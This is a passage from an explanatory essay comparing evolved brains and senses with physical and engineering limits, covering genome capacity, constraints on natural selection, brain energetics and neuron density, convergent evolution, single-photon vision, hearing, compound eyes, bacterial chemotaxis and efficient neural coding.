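Rules of this kind fit easily into a genome. A thousand types of neuron form a million ordered pairs, so storing a one-byte connection probability for each pair would take a megabyte. Such a table can also produce working circuits. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reports that in 2022 Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the connection probabilities between cell types, and their simulated spiking networks could perform basic computations and control movement without learning. But the table has only one entry for each pair of types, so it can't store information specific to individual synapses.

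Some circuits need nothing beyond such inherited rules. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) kept zebrafish under an anaesthetic that blocks spikes from 36 hours after fertilisation until they were six days old. They then tested whether the fish would turn to follow moving stripes, as fish do to hold their place in a stream. Normal fish turned the right way about 97% of the time. The treated fish did so 75% to 90% of the time, although they had never seen anything and their neurons had been almost silent while the circuit formed. They also swam less than half as often as normal fish, perhaps partly because their bodies had not developed properly. The mouse's visual map does need spontaneous activity, so how much inherited rules contribute evidently varies between circuits and species.

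### Is the genome the right thing to count?

Some biologists and philosophers think that counting the genome's bits misdescribes development. In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney reject the idea that the genome is a blueprint, because no part of it corresponds to a particular part of the body. They compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into a code and then uses a decoder to reconstruct similar ones. The code can't produce an image without the decoder.

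In an embryo, the cell is the decoder. The egg supplies the first proteins that read the DNA, and physics determines how proteins fold and how cells stick together, so the genome doesn't have to encode any of this. The decoder also changes as cells divide, because each new type of cell reads different genes. Developmental systems theory, a school in the philosophy of biology, goes further by treating the genome as one inherited resource among several, alongside the cell and its environment. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* (2023) calls genomic "encoding" a metaphor and argues that outside factors can redirect development without any change in the genome.

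The objection is correct that a complete recipe for a brain would take more than 750 megabytes. An engineer growing one in simulation would also have to specify the relevant chemistry, which happens in an embryo without instructions. But this additional information doesn't include a list of synapses. The laws of physics contain nothing about a particular brain's wiring. The egg also supplies proteins, but Mitchell and Cheney point out that the mother's genome directs their production. They agree that the genome can't specify the number, position and type of every cell.

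The outside world is a much larger source of information than the genome. Cannell roughly estimates that a person takes in 10^15 bits over a lifetime, which is comparable to the length of the list. Any detail that doesn't come from inherited rules has to come from experience or chance.

### Handicap or regulariser?

The bottleneck seems to put animals at a disadvantage to machines. An engineer can set every weight separately and copy a finished network exactly, while each animal must grow its own brain and relearn much of what its parents knew. The genome can describe a large brain only through repeated patterns, so evolution may have used a standard circuit in places where a specialised one would need fewer neurons. If so, the genome's limit would make the best possible brain worse than the best possible machine.

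On the other reading, the genome's limited capacity favoured good learning rules. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the compression as a powerful form of regularisation rather than a limitation. The strongest biological support comes from experiments that rerouted signals from the eye into the auditory pathway. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that the auditory cortex then developed groups of neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex. One set of rules can evidently organise different kinds of input. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to machines by compressing a network's learning rules rather than its weights.

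These readings are compatible, because a limit can help a designer find a good circuit and become a hindrance afterwards. An engineer can impose a bottleneck during training and then adjust every weight freely, as Shuvaev and colleagues did. Image-recognition networks that apply the same small filter across a whole picture benefit similarly from repetition. If the bottleneck did improve the brain's learning rules, engineers can use the same method in machines.

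A short description doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed to run a network. The digit recogniser generated from 1,973 numbers still does about 636,000 multiplications for each image. But regular wiring can sometimes be run with fewer multiplications. Hamidi and colleagues found that a generated grid of 80 × 80 weights could be reconstructed with 90% fidelity from at most seven simple patterns. Applying seven patterns takes 2 × 80 × 7 = 1,120 multiplications, compared with 6,400 for the full grid. If the brain's inborn wiring is equally regular, a machine might reproduce it with several times fewer operations. The missing 10% could matter, though, and synapses changed by experience are probably much less regular than inborn ones.

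## What could natural selection not reach?

A small genome limits which wiring plans an animal can inherit. Natural selection is also limited to modifying brains that already work. Some better brains may therefore never have evolved, even though cells could have built them.

### Small steps, weak benefits and limited time

Selection acts on mutations, which are random changes in DNA. A new design usually spreads only if the animals at every intermediate stage survive and reproduce about as well as their rivals. Selection can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse, even though some larger set of changes would improve it.

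*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an essay on improving the human body, gives the appendix as a possible example of a trait that natural selection could not remove. Appendicitis often killed people before surgery existed, so our ancestors might have done better without an appendix. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection could not shrink it gradually. Selection also cannot easily separate the good and bad effects of a single gene. For example, one variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but protects children against diarrhoea.

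Chance can also eliminate a useful mutation. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring in a population of N breeding animals. By a standard formula from population genetics, the probability that a single new copy eventually spreads to the whole population is

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

The effective population size of human ancestors was very roughly 10,000. In a population that size, a new mutation with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to everyone. A benefit of 0.1% raises the chance to 1 in 500, but a benefit of 0.001% raises it only to about 1 in 16,000. Mutations with such weak benefits spread or disappear mostly through genetic drift, which is random change in how common a mutation is.

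Genetic drift probably hasn't preserved any large inefficiency in the brain. Suppose that an animal's number of offspring rises in proportion to the energy it saves. The human brain uses a fifth of the body's resting energy, so a mutation that cut the brain's use by 1% would give a benefit of 0.2%, easily enough for selection to favour it. Only savings of about a ten-thousandth of the brain's energy or less would be too small for selection to act on. Many such missed savings could add up, but drift can't explain why an improvement that halves the brain's energy use never spread.

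Even a mutation that is not lost to drift takes a long time to spread. A mutation with a 0.1% benefit multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by about 1.001 each generation, so going from 0.01% of the population to 50% takes ln(9,999)/0.001, or about 9,200 generations. For humans that is about 230,000 years, most of the history of our species. Bostrom and colleagues give this figure for a recessive mutation, but a recessive mutation would take far longer because it works only in animals with two copies. Nervous systems have had more than 500 million years to evolve, so lack of time mainly affects recent abilities such as human reasoning.

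### Two famous design flaws

The vertebrate retina seems to be built backwards. Its light-sensing cells lie at the back, so light has to pass through layers of neurons to reach them. The axons that carry signals to the brain run along the front and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has an eye much like ours, but its light-sensing cells face the light and their axons leave from behind, so it has no blind spot.

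The neurons in front block less light than one might expect. *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (Franze, Grosche and colleagues, 2007) found that light shone through guinea pig retinas passed best through Müller cells, long support cells that cross the retina from front to back. These cells bend light more strongly than the tissue around them, which keeps the light inside, as in a glass fibre. The study also found that placing a single cell between the ends of two misaligned optical fibres let up to nine times as much light reach the second fibre. A later study, *Müller Glial Cell-Provided Cellular Light Guidance through the Vital Guinea-Pig Retina*, found that the cells also reduce scattering in living retina.

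The remaining loss is small. In earlier measurements, the retina scattered 1% to 5% of incoming light backwards, and Franze and colleagues think the total scattered in all directions is at least twice that. No inner layers cover the light-sensing cells in the fovea, the central part of the human retina that we use for sharp vision. The blind spot takes up less than 1% of each eye's field of view, and the other eye can usually see that area.

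The backward arrangement may also have advantages. Technion's *Color sorting in the retina by natural optical fibers* reports that Müller cells guide red and green light to the cells for daytime colour vision and let blue and violet light leak to the cells for night vision. This sorting reportedly improves daytime peripheral vision up to tenfold. However, improving a backward retina doesn't show that a forward-facing one would be worse.

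A stronger defence is that the layout saves space. The vertebrate retina processes images before sending them to the brain, and its neurons occupy space inside the eye that would otherwise be empty. An octopus does most of this processing in large lobes behind its eyes. Kröger and Biehlmaier calculated in 2009 that the space saved matters most in small eyes, while in large eyes the scattering may make the backward retina worse. Early vertebrates had small eyes, so the layout may have suited them and persisted in larger descendants that would have done better with the octopus's layout. This would be path dependence, in which a design depends on the steps that led to it.

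The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a clearer case. It controls most of the muscles of the voice box, but on the left side it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the aorta (the main artery from the heart) and goes back up the neck. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly to the gills, passing behind an artery. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve with it. Each extra millimetre did almost no harm, whereas moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a change early in the embryo's development.

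The direct route works. In fewer than 1% of people, the artery that normally holds the right-hand nerve down develops differently, and the nerve goes straight to the voice box. The nerve also supplies the windpipe and gullet along its usual route, which some see as a reason for that route, but separate branches could supply them instead.

In a human, the left nerve's detour is roughly 25 centimetres. At 50 metres per second, a plausible speed for a thick motor axon, the detour delays a signal by about 5 milliseconds, and the extra nerve weighs less than a gram. In a giraffe, the detour is about 4 metres and the delay about 80 milliseconds. That delay could matter for a fast reflex, but it matters little for swallowing or making a sound.

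Both flaws look absurd but do little harm, and the most serious limits may be in parts that look well designed. Bostrom and colleagues note that bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but have no way to join them into continuous metal, and that evolution probably could not have produced silicon chips. Selection could refine the axon but could not make it carry signals as fast as a copper wire.

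### What limits the size of a brain?

A larger brain needs more food. The human brain uses an unusually high share of the body's resting energy. Leonard, Snodgrass and Robertson put the share at 8% to 10% in other primates and 3% to 5% in other mammals. Yet a human at rest uses no more energy than any other mammal of the same size, so humans must have saved energy somewhere else.

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a smaller gut freed up energy for the larger human brain. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and it is smaller in humans than in a typical primate of our size. Better food would have made a smaller gut sufficient. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts that animals with larger brains have smaller guts, or that their other energy-intensive organs are smaller.

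Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested whether mammals with larger brains have smaller guts or smaller versions of other organs that use a lot of energy. They studied 100 species, including 23 primates, and found no sign of this after allowing for body size, according to *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*. Species with larger brains did carry less fat.

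Fish fit the original hypothesis better. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found shorter guts in the larger-brained species of cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika. Researchers have also bred guppies for large or small brains, and after two generations the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9%. The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and 19% fewer young, as Time's *Big Brains* reported. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) found that the large-brained guppies didn't digest their food any better, and that the females grew more slowly when young. Larger brains can therefore evolve very quickly, but brains may stay small because fish with larger ones have fewer offspring.

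Aiello warned in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* against extending the guppy result to other animals, and said that different species may make different trade-offs to support large brains. The evidence from humans is still weak. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition*, scanned 70 women and estimated that investment in the brain reduces investment in other lean tissue, but the margin of error included no effect. Isler suggests in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* that humans could also have saved energy by growing slowly and walking on two legs.

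The time available for eating sets another limit. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that an ape living on raw food can't eat enough to support both a very large body and very many neurons. The human brain uses about 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, so each extra billion needs about 5 kilocalories a day. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend up to eight hours a day finding food, according to Scientific American. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking freed our ancestors from this limit about 1.5 million years ago, though archaeologists have found little evidence of fire from that time.

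Birth limits the size of a baby's head, because walking upright restricts the shape of the mother's pelvis. But the brain does most of its growing after birth, so a narrow birth canal doesn't directly limit its adult size. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that growing more of the brain later means a long childhood, which was very risky for our ancestors. Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism is a tighter limit than her pelvis, and that birth comes when the fetus needs nearly as much energy as she can supply.

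### Smaller brains with more neurons

Selection has packed neurons much more tightly in some animals than in others. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that the brains of parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Some have as many neurons in the pallium as primates with much larger brains.

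Primates pack neurons far more tightly than rodents. In primates, doubling the brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons, but in rodents it adds only 60%, because the neurons get larger too. Scientific American reports that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, would weigh 45 kilograms instead of 1.4. A brain with that many neurons at twice the primate density would weigh 0.7 kilograms, if neurons could be packed that densely in a brain that large.

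Primate brains are therefore not the smallest that can hold their number of neurons. In the earlier formula, C / C_lim for volume per neuron is at least 2 if a large brain can be as dense as a parrot's. University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* suggests that flight favoured a light brain, a pressure that primates didn't face to the same degree. But smaller neurons may make fewer connections, so a bird's brain may not do twice as much computation per gram. Birds' behaviour is still some evidence that their brains do a great deal of computation per gram. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

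### Does convergence show an optimum?

Birds manage this without the six-layered neocortex that mammals have. Much of their processing happens in the dorsal ventricular ridge, which looks like a set of disorderly clumps. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that its circuits nevertheless resemble those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

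Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. In both birds and mammals, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. The researchers marked neurons that formed at different times in chick embryos and compared them with those of mice. The receiving neurons were among the first to form in the chick's ridge, whereas other neurons form first in mice. Excitatory neurons in the two animals also used different combinations of genes. The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately and became alike, which biologists call convergence.

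Convergent evolution can be evidence of an optimal design, because lineages that start from different designs are unlikely to reach the same one by accident. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic circuit arrangement for tasks such as vision and navigation. According to the magazine, this suggests that the design has little room left for improvement.

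But birds and mammals also started with much of the same material. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the inhibitory neurons of the two groups are very similar, and another 2025 study found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* goes further, describing the underlying cell populations as deeply conserved across vertebrates despite differences in anatomy. Experts still disagree about whether the new results favour Karten or Puelles.

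The octopus is a better test, since its last common ancestor with vertebrates had at most a very simple brain. Maria Tosches, who studies how vertebrate brains evolved, told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, but that outside the vertebrates "it's a wild west". The octopus's cognitive structures look nothing like ours, yet it can solve puzzles and unscrew jars. Very different brain layouts can evidently produce intelligent behaviour, even if some of their small circuits are alike.

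All these animals also use neurons, with the same kinds of ion channel and chemical synapse. Their convergence on similar arrangements can suggest that those are good ways to arrange neurons, but it can't show that neurons are good components. Similarly, birds, bats and insects independently evolved flapping wings, but this doesn't show that wings are better than propellers, which none of them evolved. Convergence is therefore evidence that C / C_lim is small, but provides almost no information about C_lim / C_free.

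### Three reasons an engineer might do better

When someone proposes an improvement to the human body, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking why we haven't already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer: trade-offs may have changed since the trait evolved, we may have goals other than reproduction, or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. We can sort the brain's limits in the same way.

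| Reason | Limits on the brain | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed trade-offs | Scarce food, a small and light head, long childhoods | Supply kilowatts of power and fill a building |
| Different goals | Neurons that run a body, find mates and care for young | Leave out whatever the machine's tasks don't need |
| Evolutionary restrictions | Slow signals, a small genome, no redesign from scratch | Use metal and silicon, copy finished weights, start again |

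Some limits belong in more than one row. Bostrom and colleagues warn that "evolution couldn't do it" is a good answer only if evolution had no other way to get the same effect. This condition holds for the speed of wires but only partly for noise. Simon Laughlin, who studied noise in thin axons, told Scientific American that cells could use stiffer, steadier ion channels but would need more energy to control them. Noise therefore belongs partly under changed trade-offs.

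The number of operations a system needs could depend heavily on its goals. An elephant has 97% of its neurons in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate its movements, and a machine without a body might need no equivalent. But a robot would need one, and being able to omit the cerebellum doesn't show how efficiently the remaining neurons work.

Bostrom and Sandberg also designed the test for small changes to a body that already works. They compare such changes to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, which is much easier than designing a car. Someone who builds a thinking machine from scratch avoids more of the brain's limits than someone who modifies a brain, but also has to replace everything that selection did well.

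## Do evolved sensors work near physical limits?

Natural selection has brought some sense cells close to a physical limit. In a cell used for night vision, a single photon can measurably change the electrical current. Selection might have brought the rest of the brain close to physical limits too.

### What faint flashes revealed

At night, about 100 million rods, the retina's most sensitive cells, absorb light in packets called photons. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne tried to find out how few photons a person needs to see a flash. Observers let their eyes adapt to the dark, then reported whether they saw each faint flash. According to the review *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, the four main observers saw 60% of the flashes when 48 to 148 photons reached the front of the eye.

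The eye loses many of these photons before they reach a rod, and nobody knew exactly how many. Hecht's team avoided the problem by using the randomness of light. Even flashes of fixed strength deliver varying numbers of photons. If the rods absorb an average of a photons per flash, the probability that they absorb at least θ is

P = 1 − e^(−a) × [1 + a + a²/2! + ... + a^(θ−1)/(θ−1)!].

Suppose a person sees a flash whenever the rods absorb at least θ photons. The table shows how much brighter the flashes must get for the person to see 80% of them instead of 20%.

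| Photons needed (θ) | Average absorbed when 20% are seen | Average absorbed when 80% are seen | Increase in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 7.2 times |
| 2 | 0.82 | 3.0 | 3.6 times |
| 6 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 times |
| 20 | 16.2 | 23.6 | 1.5 times |

The last column doesn't depend on how much light the eye loses, because the loss reduces both averages by the same factor. Researchers can therefore work out θ from how steeply an observer's responses rise with brightness. *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina* (Rieke and Baylor, 1998) reports that Hecht's team used this method to estimate θ at 5 to 7 photons, spread over about 500 rods. If six photons land on 500 rods at random, the chance that any two hit the same rod is only 3%, so a single photon must be enough to make a rod respond.

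In the late 1970s Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau confirmed this by drawing single toad rods into a glass tube and measuring their current. Dim flashes reduced the current in steps that matched 0, 1 or 2 absorbed photons, and each occurred about as often as the Poisson formula predicts. The experiment in *Controllable stimulation of retinal rod cells using single photons* (2013) removed the remaining uncertainty about the light by sending photons from a true single-photon source down an optical fibre to a rod.

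### How a rod amplifies one photon

A photon of blue-green light carries about 4 × 10^-19 joules, as much energy as four ATP molecules supply. The photon only triggers the rod's signal, and the rod's own stored energy powers it.

In darkness, sodium ions flow into the rod through channels that a small molecule, cGMP, holds open. A photon changes the shape of one molecule of rhodopsin, the rod's light-absorbing pigment. Within a second, that molecule activates about 1,000 copies of a protein called transducin. Each transducin switches on an enzyme that destroys at least 50 cGMP molecules. As the cGMP level falls, several hundred channels close, and a channel that stays closed for one second keeps out more than 10,000 ions. In total, one photon keeps at least a million ions out of the cell. The current falls by 2% to 5%, which changes the rod's voltage and the amount of transmitter it releases.

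The size of a rod's response to a single photon typically varies by only a fifth of its average, even though a single rhodopsin molecule starts the response. If that molecule switched off in one random step, the response would vary by as much as its average. With k equal random steps, the variation falls to 1/√k of the average, so one fifth would take 25 steps. According to *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, rhodopsin switches off in several steps, and calcium feedback evens out much of the remaining variation.

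### False alarms in the dark

Heat occasionally changes the shape of a rhodopsin molecule without any light, and the rod then responds exactly as it would to a photon. Rieke and Baylor report that this happens about once every 90 seconds in a mammal's rod. Each rod holds about 10^8 rhodopsin molecules, so a given molecule does this about once in 300 years. The part of rhodopsin that absorbs light is about 1,000 times less stable outside its protein. If it were that unstable inside the protein, each rod would produce at least six false signals a second, which would make night vision useless.

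Rare false alarms still add up over many rods. A group of 500 rods produces an average of 1.1 false signals every fifth of a second. If a person reported a flash whenever such a group produced at least one signal in that time, they would answer "yes" 67% of the time in complete darkness. Requiring two signals would lower this to 30%, and requiring six would lower it to 0.1%. The vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1956 that noise of this kind explains why people need several photons to see a flash although a rod needs only one to respond, an argument that *Thinking about the brain* retells. The noise also explains why another researcher, van der Velden, had found a threshold of only two photons in the 1940s, since his observers more often reported flashes that had not happened.

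The rate of false signals that researchers infer from people's answers is within a factor of 2 of the rate in single rods. Rieke and Baylor conclude that the neurons after the rods add almost no noise when they process these signals.

Rods have a second source of noise, because the enzyme that breaks down cGMP also switches on by itself. *Continuous Rod Noise and Nonlinear Synaptic Filtering Shape Signal Detection* (Bocchero and Pahlberg, 2026) reports that reducing this noise improved the detection of very faint light. But the enzyme's background activity also helps the rod recover quickly after a photon, so a rod with less of this noise would probably recover more slowly. The noise may be part of the best achievable trade-off between sensitivity and speed.

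### Can a person see one photon?

A rod's response to one photon doesn't guarantee that the person notices anything. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can notice a single photon, using a crystal that occasionally split a photon from a laser pulse into two lower-energy photons. A camera detected one of the pair while the other travelled towards the observer's eye. When the camera detected exactly one photon, the researchers could be almost certain that no more than one had reached the eye.

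Three men in their twenties took part. In each trial they heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart, only one of which came with a laser pulse. They chose the sound they thought had come with light, then rated their confidence on a three-point scale. By guessing, they would have been right half the time.

Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 qualified as single-photon trials, and the men were right in 51.6% of them. That is about 39 more correct answers than guessing would give, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.0545). Combining this result with results from an ordinary dim light source lowered P to 0.014. In the 242 trials where the men were most confident, they were right 60% of the time (P = 0.001).

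Even a perfect observer could not have scored much higher. The second photon reached the eye in only about 20% of single-photon trials, and about 30% of the photons that reach the eye produce a signal in a rod, so only about 6% of the trials produced a signal. Someone who recognised every signal and guessed in the other trials would be right about 53% of the time.

The men scored 56% when the camera had detected another photon within the previous ten seconds. After longer gaps they scored 51.0%, which was not significantly better than guessing, although their most confident answers were still significantly better than chance. Tinsley and colleagues suggest that one photon makes the visual system more sensitive for a few seconds.

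In *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (2024), Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues doubt that people can see single photons. They consider the reported effect too small and too close to chance. They also mention their own near-identical experiments, unpublished at the time, in which people did no better than guessing despite more trials.

In a published experiment, five observers had to say either which of two moments contained a flash or which of two flashes was brighter. If the visual system simply added up photons, detecting a flash in darkness would take a smaller difference in brightness than telling two dim flashes apart, because brighter flashes vary more in how many photons they deliver. The observers instead needed a larger difference to detect a flash.

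The observers came close to the physical limit when comparing flashes but stayed far from it when detecting one in darkness, and recordings from macaque retinas suggest why. The retina's output neurons, called ganglion cells, include ON cells, which fire more when light increases. In the model that best fits the recordings, a group of about 2,000 rods affects an ON cell only if at least two photons arrive close together in time. This threshold removes noise, but also most signals from isolated photons. Once a dim flash has brought the cells to the threshold, every further photon affects their response.

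The question remains open. Estimates of the fewest absorbed photons a person can detect range from a few to several tens, according to *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*. Vanderleek (2025) reported in *One photon in a sea of darkness* that physicists at Leiden University were still testing whether people can perceive a single photon.

### Ears, insect eyes and bacteria

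Hearing depends on hair cells in the inner ear, which have bundles of stiff projections. Sound bends the bundle and opens ion channels, but heat also makes the bundle shake. Heat moves a spring of stiffness κ at random by about √(kT/κ), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For a frog's hair bundle, with a stiffness of roughly 0.001 newtons per metre, this is about 2 nanometres. The faintest audible sounds probably move a bundle by only a few tenths of a nanometre. The ear can still detect them if it averages over time. If the random motion changes every 0.1 milliseconds, averaging over a tenth of a second reduces it to about 0.1 nanometres. By this rough estimate, hearing works within a few times the thermal limit. Winfried Denk and Watt Webb found more direct evidence in 1989, when they showed that the voltage inside frog hair cells followed the thermal motion of the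 bundles.

An insect's compound eye consists of many small lenses that point in slightly different directions. Narrower lenses allow the eye to sample more directions, but they also blur the image more, because light spreads out as it passes through a small opening. This spreading, called diffraction, covers an angle of about λ/D for light of wavelength λ and a lens of width D. On an eye of radius R, neighbouring lenses point D/R apart. Making the two angles equal gives a good compromise,

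D = √(λR).

The formula gives lenses 26 micrometres wide for a honeybee's eye, which has a radius of about 1.4 millimetres. The largest real lenses are about 25 micrometres wide. In 1952 Barlow compared 27 species of bees, wasps and their relatives and found that lens width grows roughly with the square root of eye size, as the formula predicts.

Closer measurements showed that bacteria work further from the physical limit than they first appeared to. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards the food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. A cell senses the concentration only through molecules that reach its receptors at random, which limits its accuracy. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated this limit. For a count of N molecules, the relative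 error is about 1/√N.

In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 120,000 molecules of aspartate, an attractant, reach the receptors each second at a concentration of 1 micromolar. Over a 1.2-second run, the count is uncertain by 0.27%. If the concentration rises by a factor of 2.7 over a centimetre, a typical run towards the attractant increases the concentration by only 0.14%. Even a cell that counted every arriving molecule could not reliably tell from one run whether it was heading up the gradient.

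Berg and Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly and colleagues point out that Berg and Purcell calculated what a cell could measure in principle, not what real cells measure. Mattingly's team tracked swimming cells and recorded how the enzyme that controls tumbling responds to small changes in concentration. In shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity carried at most about 1.4% of the information in the arriving molecules. Noise in the cell's own signalling destroyed the rest. Even a poor sensor can detect a strong signal, so the share rose to about 10% in steeper gradients.

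A 2019 study estimated that another bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, came within a factor of about 6 of the limit. Mattingly's team argues that the study underestimated how long a cell can average its measurements, and that the gap is about 90 times larger than it estimated.

Losing information may harm the cell less than it seems to. Endres (2026) notes in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that, in simulations, an ideal cell that used all the information climbed the gradient only a few times faster. *E. coli* also has to detect many substances over a wide range of concentrations, and a more accurate sensor might use too much energy. Mattingly and colleagues suggest checking whether any mutants get closer to the limit. If some do, then the drawbacks of greater accuracy or the demands of other tasks hold normal cells back.

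### Coding what the senses pick up

A neuron can produce only a limited range of voltages, and noise makes nearby voltages hard to distinguish. The neuron conveys the most information if it uses every distinguishable voltage level equally often. Suppose it has four levels and uses them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Each response then carries 1.47 bits, compared with 2 bits if it used all four equally often.

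In 1981 Simon Laughlin tested whether a neuron in the fly's visual system uses its range this well. Let p(c) be how often each contrast c occurs in the fly's surroundings. If noise is the same at every level, the best response, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

r(c) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all contrasts x below c.

The neuron should therefore respond at 70% of its range to a contrast higher than 70% of those it encounters. Its response then changes most steeply across the most common contrasts. Laughlin calculated the predicted response curve using only contrasts measured in natural scenes. His recordings from neurons that receive signals from the fly's light-sensitive cells closely matched this curve.

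The vertebrate retina's 100 million rods send their signals to the brain through only about a million axons. Barlow suggested in 1961 that the senses save capacity by removing redundancy. Images contain a lot of redundancy because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. If the correlation between two points is 0.9 and their brightness follows a bell curve, one point provides 1.2 bits of information about the other. Many ganglion cells remove some of this redundancy by subtracting the brightness of the surrounding area from that of the centre.

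Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out in 1990 how a retinal ganglion cell should filter an image. In bright light it should subtract the signal from surrounding points, but in dim light, where random variation in photons hides small differences, it should average over neighbouring points. Real ganglion cells change in roughly this way as light fades. But in 2005 Jason Puchalla and colleagues recorded from groups of ganglion cells in salamanders and found that the cells together represented the same visual information about ten times over. Each cell can therefore match the theory of efficient coding while the population remains highly redundant. Some of this redundancy may protect against noise or make the signals easier for the brain to use.

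### From good parts to a good brain?

These examples are not a random sample, because scientists study rods and hair cells partly for their impressive performance, and textbooks repeat the most impressive cases. The retina's cones, which handle daylight and colour, are less impressive. By Rieke and Baylor's figures, a cone responds to about 5% of the photons that reach it, compared with 25% for a rod, and produces more than 1,000 false signals a second, about 80,000 times as many as a rod. In daylight there are so many photons that this hardly matters. Selection seems to have brought sensors close to a physical limit mainly where the limit affects survival.

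The result also depends on which limit researchers choose. Nelson, a physicist who studies vision, notes that the faintest flash people can reliably report contains around 100 photons, although human vision is often said to be sensitive to single photons. The table compares night vision with four limits. The detection limit assumes a noiseless cell that must choose correctly between a flash and darkness 75% of the time. The energy figure assumes that a toad's rod, with a current of 18 picoamperes in darkness, absorbs one photon every ten seconds.

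| What is measured | Physical limit | Actual performance | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two dim flashes, people | Random variation in photons | Close to the limit | Small |
| Share of photons at the retina that produce a response, rods | 100% | About 25% | 4 times |
| Absorbed photons needed to detect a flash, macaque ganglion cells | 0.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 7 to 10 times |
| Energy used per absorbed photon, toad rod | 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit | 4 × 10^-11 joules | About 10^10 times |

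The rod uses so much energy because it has to keep pumping out ions between photons. It is an excellent photon detector, but it uses far more energy per bit than the thermodynamic minimum.

Physicists can calculate the limits of sensors. For some perceptual tasks, researchers can also work out the best accuracy that the available information allows. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* does this for depth judgments and finds that variation in the images themselves limits people's performance. But a limit on accuracy doesn't establish how few operations the task requires. Nobody knows the smallest number of operations needed to plan a journey or understand a sentence, so we can't measure how far the brain is from that minimum.

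A poor design can also have good parts. Each lens in a bee's eye is about the best size for a compound eye. But a compound eye needs a radius equal to the wavelength of light, λ, divided by the square of the angle it can resolve. To see as sharply in every direction as people do at the centre of their vision, about a sixtieth of a degree, it would need a radius of about 6 metres. An eye with one large lens can see that sharply at its centre with a radius of about 12 millimetres. In the earlier formula, C / C_lim for the size of a bee's eye may be close to 1 while C_lim / C_free is large. The vertebrate retina, which has excellent rods but is built backward, may be another example.

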